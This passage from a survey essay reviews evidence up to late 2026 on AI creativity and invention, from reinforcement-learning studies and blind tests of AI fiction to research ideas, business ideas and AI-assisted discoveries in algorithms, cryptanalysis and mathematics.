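Some later studies found that models trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of their untrained versions even when both had many attempts. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model learned to write exact statements of what a program should do. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 33 problems after reinforcement learning that it had not solved before, and failed on one that it had. The gap was still narrowing at 256 attempts, so more attempts might have closed some of it. Even so, the result conflicts with the title of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical analysis according to which every gain in success with one attempt comes with a loss in success with many attempts.

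In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two successive searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Of 100 such questions, the trained model could solve five that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts, and could no longer solve one that the original had solved. Zhai and colleagues call this a real expansion, but the evidence is weak. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the model became able to solve three and unable to solve three others, so differences of this size can arise largely by chance.

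Experiments with artificial tasks provide better evidence, because researchers know exactly what the model was trained on. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented rules for shortening strings of letters. For example, one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". They trained a small model from scratch on single applications of these rules, then asked it to reduce long strings to one letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more space than the model had.

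The original model solved none of the 32 hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only properly formatted solutions with the right final letter, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a", which combines two rules in one step. Since the researchers knew all the rules, they could check that the shortcuts were valid. The model later reused them on other problems.

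For comparison, they trained another copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first but then stalled, and it learned many invalid shortcuts. A likely reason is that imitation copies everything in a successful attempt, including its mistakes. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it discourages steps that appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones.

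Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The model applied one shortcut that had never appeared in the examples or been needed during training. It replaced "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with "X", which is correct because the part in brackets is always false. The model used this shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 test circuits.

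These shortcuts are new combinations of familiar rules, and each then serves as a single piece in later solutions. Arthur and Polak's program reused its circuits in much the same way. The result depends on the tight limit on space, since with more space the original model might have solved more of the problems by the long route.

#### When training can combine skills

Other attempts to get new combinations have had mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but mostly failed at problems that required both. By contrast, in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target solved problems whose solutions had a structure absent from their training.

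*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) convincingly explains much of the disagreement. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 40718 becomes 07184. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 40718 becomes 70718. All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem that required combining them.

Qu then gave all three models the same reinforcement learning. Two did not improve, while the third, a version of Google's Gemma, went from 0% to an average of 48%. Before this training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes apparently gave the training something to reward. When Qu first showed one of the other two models 100 worked examples of mixed problems, reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 6% to 45%.

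Two other studies fit this explanation. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement on chained problems unless the earlier training had included some simple chains. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone left models below 3% on chains of four string operations. Models that had first trained on composed examples reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%.

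The evidence by late 2026 therefore suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a language model combinations of skills that it almost never produced before, if the model succeeds often enough for training to reward it. Otherwise, people have to supply examples, easier problems or rewards for partial progress. Arthur and Polak's program also depended on intermediate steps supplied by people.

Evidence that models can invent entirely new methods is much weaker. *OMEGA* also included problems that required a different strategy from the one the models had practised, and scores on most of these stayed near zero after training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The trained models succeeded 60 to 70% of the time on new combinations, such as a box that both rotates and moves, but almost never when the motion required a different kind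 of solution. Most of the experiments in this dispute used small models and short training, so they don't show what the largest models can do.

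## Stories, hypotheses and business plans written by language models, 2022 to 2026

Experiments with small models can isolate what training adds, but Fletcher's prediction was about finished products. In 2021 he said that computers could not write even "the clumsiest fairytale", and his argument equally rules out computer-made hypotheses and business plans.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 soon disproved the claim that AI could not write a fairytale, since anyone could ask for one and get a coherent story. It is harder to find out whether models write well or produce anything new, and harder still to find out whether their hypotheses are correct and their business plans work.

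### Short fiction in blind tests

A fair comparison has to hide who wrote each story, because many readers rate a story lower if they think a machine wrote it. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 people in which the label "AI" lowered ratings of the same text. Justin Berg, a co-author, said in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the effect, including presenting the work as a collaboration. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference between stories labelled as human, which averaged 4.72, and those labelled as AI, which averaged 4.52, but with only about 250 readers it could easily have missed a real gap of that size.

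Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran one of the most careful blind tests. They asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes for passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each of 30 authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on that author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared passages in pairs, one human and one AI, and chose between them. The writers never judged their own work.

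| Odds ratio (above 1 favours AI) | Style, instructions only | Quality, instructions only | Style, fine-tuned | Quality, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 0.16 | 0.13 | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| General readers | 1.06 | 1.82 | 16.65 | 5.42 |

Each figure is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which makes preferences look larger than they are. For example, the 1.87 means that trained writers chose the fine-tuned model's passage for quality about 58% of the time, since (58/42) ÷ (42/58) is about 1.9. General readers chose it 70% of the time.

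The trained writers strongly preferred human work to passages from models that had not been fine-tuned, partly because the AI passages contained more clichés. Fine-tuning removed many of these clichés. An AI detector flagged 97% of the passages written without fine-tuning and 3% of those written with it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that the writers' preference for the fine-tuned AI prose shook their confidence in their own taste.

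This is good evidence that a computer can write prose that isn't clumsy, but weak evidence of originality, because the fine-tuned models had trained on everything the author wrote and their task was to imitate it. The instructions also specified the content in detail, so a person had already decided what each passage was about.

Tests of whole stories leave more to the model. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Readers often rated the AI stories higher. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that this was particularly true when they wrongly believed that a person had written them. With so many readers, the study could reliably detect a difference between these particular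 stories, but six stories are too few to reveal much about AI fiction in general. ChatGPT's three may have been unusually good, or the human three unusually dull.

Tutone and colleagues used more stories, 100 by people and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a five-point scale, blind readers gave the AI stories 3.27 for creativity and the human ones 3.16, a difference that chance could explain. The only clear differences, in elaboration and, surprisingly, authenticity, favoured AI. The human stories had been posted on a Reddit forum by their writers, so the comparison was with hobbyists. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites a 2024 assessment in which stories by successful professional authors passed three to ten times as many tests of creativity as models' stories did, although the models have improved since.

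### One good story or thousands of similar ones

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores quality, novelty and diversity separately, because a model could write one excellent story and then repeat it for everyone who asked. Novelty is how far an answer departs from the usual ones, and diversity is how much a model's answers differ from each other. Across 17 models and eight tasks, novelty scores often correlated weakly or even negatively with the other scores, so a high quality score is not evidence of novelty or diversity.

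The evidence on diversity is mostly unfavorable to the models. *Echoes in AI* (Xu et al., 2025) found that when a model wrote alternative versions of a story, elements of its plots kept recurring, while the models rarely recreated plots that people had written. Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o-mini write 11,800 stories for different countries. *The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026) reports that these stories overwhelmingly had one plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. Because the stories came from one small model answering one generic request, they are better evidence of the model's default than of its range.

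In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison. They had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five models. The resulting collection had 61,608 stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time and whether the protagonist's choices resolve the plot.

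A classifier that used only the answers about narrative, not style, separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones, and there were no subplots in 79% of AI stories and 57% of human ones. Human stories more often had morally ambivalent protagonists and jumped around in time.

AI stories also had tighter chains of cause and effect than human ones, and their typical weakness is that everything connects too neatly. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if Fletcher were right that computers cannot represent causes.

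Russell and colleagues also measured how rare each story's combination of features was. Each prompt had six stories, one by a person and five by models, and the human story was the rarest for 57.8% of prompts, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. Nearly a quarter of human stories were among the rarest tenth of the whole collection, compared with 7.1% of AI stories. Because there were five times as many AI stories, that tenth still contained more of them, about 3,600 compared with roughly 2,500 human stories.

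The comparison was also somewhat unequal, because the human stories came from published anthologies by many authors, each developing their own idea, while each model wrote more than 10,000 stories from somebody else's premise. Ten thousand stories by one person would probably resemble each other too. But this doesn't explain why models from five companies resembled each other. Even the two most different models were closer to each other, on average, than any model was to the human authors.

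The models may also be growing more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They asked the models for unusual uses of ordinary objects and gave them 100 open-ended requests typical of users. They used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the distance between answers from different companies' models. For unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For the open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

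The downward trend held whichever models Patel and colleagues picked to represent each company. But they collected one answer per model for each request, and treated a whole list of uses as a single answer. Newer models might therefore look more alike partly because they write lists of similar length and layout. The researchers conclude that models are becoming less creative, which goes further than their measurements, because two answers can be similar and both be better than earlier ones.

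People who use the models can also end up writing more alike. Patel and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which readers judged stories more creative and better written when the writers had received ideas from AI. Those stories were also more similar to one another than stories by writers who worked alone.

### When a model marks the stories

Human readers are slow and expensive, so many studies have a language model score the writing. Tutone and colleagues tested a model judge on their 200 stories. It gave every AI story the maximum of 5 for creativity and for originality, while human stories averaged 4.90 and 4.68. The judge had no information about who wrote each story, so the difference came from something in the text. Its surprise scores for the human stories were almost uncorrelated with readers' scores (0.01). Its creativity scores depended most on how elaborate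 a story was.

Formulas did no better. Researchers sometimes use one of them, perplexity, as a sign of originality because it measures how unpredictable each word is to a language model. Readers tended, if anything, to rate the less predictable stories slightly lower. A surprising word is easy to produce by accident and may just make the story harder to follow.

Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge. Hou and colleagues are more optimistic about the method because they tested whether their judges agreed with trained researchers and experts well enough to replace one of them. This check is sensible but has to be repeated for each task, because a judge that can tell whether a use for a bottle is unusual may still be unable to tell whether a plot twist is good.

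A poor judge also does more harm in training than in a study. If a judge mistakes elaboration for creativity, reinforcement learning on its judgments will teach the model to elaborate.

### Whether models can sustain a novel

A novel is a harder test than a short story because something on page 300 may depend on a detail from page 10. Elkins, who disputed Fletcher's proof in 2022, now gives three reasons why current models struggle at this length.

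1. Events in a plot should be surprising when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth and Darcy look like an impossible couple at first, yet by the end they seem well matched. Elkins calls this narrative causation.
2. Later events change the importance of earlier details. A casual dinner guest in a mystery becomes crucial once the reader learns that the guest is the murderer.
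3. Feeling has to develop on several scales at once, from single words to scenes to the whole book, so that the prose prepares for a climax long before it comes.

A model that writes from left to right finishes each sentence before working out what later chapters will need. This resembles the argument that next-token training teaches planning badly, and Elkins accepts that the difficulty is a matter of degree. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model writing rhyming couplets chose possible rhyme words before it began the line, so it planned ahead, but only by a line or two.

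Elkins also cites reading tests. In one, models judged claims about novels with 59.8% accuracy when a single sentence could settle the claim, and 41.6% when they had to reason about the whole book. The test dates from 2024 and, as Elkins points out, does not measure surprise or inevitability. It is also only indirect evidence of how well models can write novels.

The first two limits apply mainly to a model that writes a book in one pass. Human novelists make outlines and revise. If they discover in chapter 20 that chapter 3 needs a clue, they go back and add it. A program can also draft, check and revise. Elkins says the most successful method so far has been iterative, with a person involved, and reports that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on how people access and prompt it. In one study Elkins cites, giving a model explicit information about features such as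 turning points improved its stories by more than 40%. Elkins sees no reason to assume that models will always be unable to write stories that move people.

Some newer systems keep notes on a story as they write it. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, built a program that records the characters, past events and what still has to happen in the plot, and consults this record as it writes. They tested it on stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, and neither consistency nor writing quality fell noticeably as the stories grew. Because this result only compares longer stories with shorter ones, it doesn't show whether any of them are worth reading.

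*From Personas to Plot* (2026) compared several ways of generating stories of 20 and 100 pages, but relied on two small language models to judge them. The researchers checked whether the stories supported a sample of the judges' comments. This catches invented faults, but the judges can comment accurately and still fail to mention that a story is dull. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) generated its stories chapter by chapter because many models still had trouble with long texts, and excluded some that repeated themselves, broke off or switched languages.

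Long AI fiction already has a market. Russell and colleagues report that a detector flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after a detector flagged about 78% of it. Detectors make mistakes, and they don't measure how much a person planned or revised the text.

Literary prizes have the same problem. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists three of the four winners in the general division of Japan's 2026 Hoshi award for short fiction as having used AI. In the grand prize story, *Genome Tower*, AI apparently supplied only the name of an invented disease. For *Erinnerung*, ChatGPT supplied the initial material, and the author then corrected its logic, changed the ending and added scientific content. These cases don't show that a model can write a prize-winning story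 without help, let alone a good novel.

### Research ideas before and after somebody tries them

Hypotheses have an advantage over novels as evidence of invention, because people can test them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) began by asking experts to judge untested ideas. They recruited 49 researchers in language technology to write proposals and had a program based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others on the same topics. A model rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide their origin, and 79 experts reviewed them. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

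Most of the researchers had thought of their idea on the spot, so the AI's ideas were not compared with their best work. The program's generate-and-test method also produced little variety. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranked them.

Experts can also fail to recognise an old idea. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research proposals. The experts found that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed substantially from it. Ordinary reviewers don't search that hard, so they may credit AI with some ideas that came from papers they have not read.

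In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned ideas from the first study to 43 researchers to carry out. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every main measure, including novelty. The AI ideas lost their original lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

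The second study had too few projects to establish that human ideas are better. But it shows that a proposal can sound new and exciting because nobody has yet discovered what is wrong with it. This can inflate the ratings in any study that rates ideas without testing them, including most studies of business ideas.

### Hypotheses that reached a laboratory

An unpublished hypothesis from a language model, confirmed by experiment, would count against Pearl's view that such models recombine people's explanations. Google's AI co-scientist came close to producing one in 2025. It uses several copies of the Gemini model to propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and revise the best. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These pieces build their own protein shells but need tails from viruses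 to get into a cell. The team had spent years finding the answer and had not yet published it. Within about two days, the system's top suggestion was the correct one, that the pieces use tails from many different viruses.

However, the system had access to an earlier paper in which the same team described these pieces of DNA taking tails from viruses. Penadés told New Scientist that everything needed had already been published in separate places and that the system put it together. The system therefore recombined published findings, but it reached a correct causal explanation that specialists had worked hard to find. Refusing to call this invention because it was recombination would also exclude a good deal of human science.

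Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, suggested drugs to test, and analysed the results of experiments that people ran. Based on those results, it proposed ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, and the drug improved the cells' ability to clear debris. Another language model, which Google and Yale University trained on gene activity in cells, screened more than 4,000 drugs on a computer. It predicted that one of them, silmitasertib, would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only when a small amount of a signalling protein was present. Tests on human cells supported the prediction.

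In both cases, the drug already existed and people had chosen the disease or the effect to look for. Only the link between them was new, which is what Boden calls combinational creativity. Both results come from cells in a dish, and most drugs that work there fail in patients. These results are still better evidence than any rating, because the cells could have failed to respond.

### Reusing ideas and choosing experiments

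Two results from late 2026 seem to conflict over how well models do research. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, much like the judge that gave every AI story full marks.

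A month earlier, Jaffe and Sherburn had reported in *TasteVal* that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, it designed experiments and drew conclusions while a separate coding program ran them. Compared with the best attempt by any of 24 experts on each problem, it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently.

The two findings are compatible because the tests require different things. In TasteVal, people had already chosen the problem, and each experiment returned a result that could correct a bad guess. Epoch's tasks more often required a model to decide what was interesting and when a first attempt was not good enough. This fits Felin and Holweg's view that formulating a problem is harder for AI than solving one. But Epoch held the models to the standards of a specialist group rather than comparing them with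 typical researchers, who also reuse many ideas.

### Product ideas, ventures and profits

Business ideas show the same split between quality and variety. *Ideas Are Dimes a Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023) compared 200 product ideas from university students with 200 from GPT-4. Each product had to be for college students and able to sell for less than $50. In a consumer survey, the average chance that someone would buy the product was about 40% for the students' ideas and 47% for GPT-4's, or 49% when GPT-4 had seen examples of good ideas. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best ideas, but consumers rated the students' ideas slightly more novel.

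In *The Crowdless Future?*, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with business proposals for reusing materials and reducing waste. About 300 evaluators judged 234 proposals. Proposals that people made with AI scored higher for strategic viability, financial value and overall quality than those people made alone, but lower for novelty.

The loss of variety can be large. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, examined ideas from an experiment in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. All the ideas from the group without ChatGPT were unique, compared with 6% of those from the group that used it. Nine people who used ChatGPT independently gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". This may not matter to a company that wants one sellable product, unless its competitors use the same model.

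These studies measure people's opinions of ideas, and the research proposals that lost their lead are a reason to be cautious about such opinions. Evidence from real businesses is scarcer. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly selected small-business owners in Kenya access to a GPT-4-based adviser through WhatsApp. On average, it had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while struggling ones did about 8% worse, possibly because their owners asked for help with harder problems.

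The Kenyan experiment tested advice to people who already had businesses, so it provides little evidence on whether a model can plan a new one. The difference between the two groups suggests that the value of a model's business ideas depends partly on the person using them. A direct test would randomly assign founders to ventures planned by people or by AI and track the ventures' finances for several years.

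## Algorithms, mathematics and technologies found by AI, 2022 to 2026

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why language models, which had absorbed much of what people have written, had made no discoveries by connecting facts. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice connections nobody had made, such as one that leads to a cure for a disease. Amodei answered that the models were probably not skilled enough yet. Patel recalls the question in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), an essay about a change of mind.

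Unlike Fletcher, who argued that mixing existing pieces can't produce innovation, Patel assumed that it could and wondered why it hadn't.

### Language models that rewrite programs

Four months after that interview, Google DeepMind presented FunSearch, which used a language model to find new mathematical constructions. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe its search loop in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

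1. A person writes a program that scores solutions to a problem, and another that builds solutions but has one function left open.
2. The system shows a language model some of the better versions of that function so far and asks for an improved one.
3. It runs the new version and throws it away if it crashes or takes too long.
4. It stores the others with their scores and draws on the best of them for later requests.

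This is generate and test, so it is close to Fletcher's description of how AI creates. The main difference from older systems is how the candidates vary. Koza's and Lenat's programs changed code using little information about what it meant, and Lenat found that small changes to long pieces of code rarely produced anything useful. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of code, so its changes are more likely to make sense.

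One of the problems resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features with three possible values, and players look for three cards that are either all the same or all different on every feature. The largest collection without such a trio has 20 of the 81 cards. Mathematicians also ask how large the collection can be when the cards have more features. With eight features there are 3^8 = 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection had 496 until FunSearch wrote a rule for choosing cards that produced one of 512.

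The improvement was modest, but no one had found it before. FunSearch's answers are short programs, so the researchers could also read them. In a related problem, they noticed that one program treated certain groups of coordinates alike, and they used this symmetry to search for better solutions.

DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, rewrites whole programs up to hundreds of lines long. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report testing it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers. Google put the rule into use, and it recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The rule is a working technology, though a small one, and Google's engineers supplied the problem and a simulator for testing solutions.

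### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which computers do constantly in graphics and machine learning. The ordinary method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7.

Suppose that the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The top-right entry of the answer is af + bh, which Strassen's method computes as

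a(f − h) + (a + b)h.

This still takes two multiplications, but each product also helps to compute another entry. Seven such products are enough for all four entries.

AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices that takes 48 multiplications and works when the entries are complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. Strassen's method takes 49, because it treats each matrix as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks and uses 7 block multiplications, each of which takes 7 ordinary ones.

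Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices, because a program can apply the method to blocks within blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it does so five times, which takes 48^5, or about 255 million, multiplications. Strassen's method takes 49^5, or about 282 million. (A computer also has to do additions and move data around, so the real saving in time may be smaller or disappear.)

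AlphaEvolve's method is a record only among methods that don't assume xy equals yx. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a method that also needs only 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, but it relies on that assumption, which holds for numbers but not for matrices in general. His method therefore can't be used to multiply larger matrices by dividing them into blocks and treating each block as a single entry.

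DeepMind's researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that uses gradual numerical adjustment to search for ways to multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved a better version of that program, which then found the 48-multiplication method. The researchers also supplied the goal and an exact test of success. A month later Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, gave a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

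If additions and multiplications count as the pieces, the new method is just a rearrangement of them, but so is Strassen's, which mathematicians have always considered an invention.

### Learning rules, detectors and a broken signature scheme

Researchers have also used search to find the rules by which AI systems learn. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, evolved short programs that adjust a neural network's weights during training. The search began with a widely used human-designed rule and produced one called Lion, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction opposite to

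sign(β·m + (1 − β)·g).

Here g is the current slope of the network's error with respect to that weight, m is a running average of earlier slopes, and β sets how much the average counts. The sign function keeps only whether the result is positive or negative. Lion needs less memory than the older rule, which also keeps a running record of how large the slopes are. Google's researchers removed redundant steps from the evolved program by hand. Such rules already used averages and signs, but this combination was new and useful enough to train commercial systems.

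In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues used a neural network as the learning rule. The network took an agent's actions, predictions and rewards as input and determined how to update the agent. A second level of training adjusted the network so that many agents learned better from it. The resulting rule beat human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games and also did well on games that were not used to discover it. People designed the second level of training but did not write the rule it found, and they had to study the rule afterwards to work out what some of its predictions meant.

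Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025), in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used search to design gravitational wave detectors, which are some of the most precise instruments in physics. These detectors send laser light along arms that are kilometres long and measure tiny changes in the arms' lengths as gravitational waves pass. The researchers described a large grid of possible mirrors, lasers and other parts, each with adjustable settings, and their program gradually changed the settings to reduce the simulated noise. It could in effect remove a mirror from the design, for example, by making it fully transparent.

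They published 50 detector designs that outperformed the best human one in simulations. The best could observe a volume of the universe up to 50 times as large, so it could see about 3.7 times as far, because volume grows with the cube of distance. Nobody has built any of them. Like the antennas and circuits that earlier programs evolved, the designs use parts that people listed, and the simulator uses known physics.

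Even so, one design puzzled the physicists for months. It had an extra ring, three kilometres long, in which light circulated before reaching the sensor (Ananthaswamy, 2025, *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work.*). The ring apparently reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had identified decades before but nobody had tried in an experiment. The program had no access to their work as text, so it reached the idea independently, but the principle was not new by Arthur's standard.

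Specialists can check an attack on a security system on paper or by running it, without having to build anything. HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to prove who sent a message even if attackers have quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage.

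Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the best attack from about 2^128 steps to 2^64, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. Anthropic has an interest in making its model look good, but HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). People had chosen the target, and the attack harmed no real system because nobody had deployed HAWK. Still, the method was new, and the experts who were looking for one had missed it.

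### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart when n dots are placed on a flat sheet. A square grid of 100 dots spaced one unit apart has 180 such pairs. Erdős knew of arrangements that do better for large n. He still conjectured that the number of pairs could never grow much faster than n, but the model found arrangements in which it does.

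In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that a fluid pushed by an outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The AI took 88 hours to produce the solution, according to Patel. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

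Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis limits how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from the standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error there can't exceed about 1.1 million, and that for larger numbers it never grows much faster than their square root. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results by assuming it was true.

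The proof followed several partial successes. During the summer, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but made a large advance on a related problem. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* (2026) reports that Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed the advance by a more intuitive method and extended it. On 6 October OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker statement limits the error to a fixed power of the number, and that power may be larger than the square root.

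Alpöge's timeline runs from another result OpenAI announced that day to 16 November, so the last stage took about six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that as recently as July forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement they expected one around 2035.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs that a computer can check step by step. Volunteers certified it a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted every step.

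### Old and new ideas in the proofs

A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but mathematicians have to read it to judge whether its ideas are new. They have had the most time to study the quasi-Riemann proof. They had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), it relies on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

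The evidence about the full Riemann hypothesis is less settled. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the problem in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses a simple fact about polynomials. If a polynomial of degree D is zero at N points, and is zero m times over at each of them, then

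m × N ≤ D.

A polynomial of degree 100 that is zero five times over at each point can therefore have at most 20 such points. To get a tighter limit, mathematicians look for a polynomial that is zero more times at each point. They can test for repeated zeros by differentiating, but they cannot differentiate a whole number, so the argument did not carry over to ordinary primes.

Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in the theta lift, an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. In their proof, each lift has roughly the same effect as one more repetition. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or about a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

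Theta lifts and Stepanov's method both already existed, but using so many lifts for this purpose seems to be new. Alpöge says that one of two ideas the work started from was "already new and shocking", and the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "the new ideas in this proof". However, McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts for the subject. If so, the proof was completed without the concepts that would make it easy.

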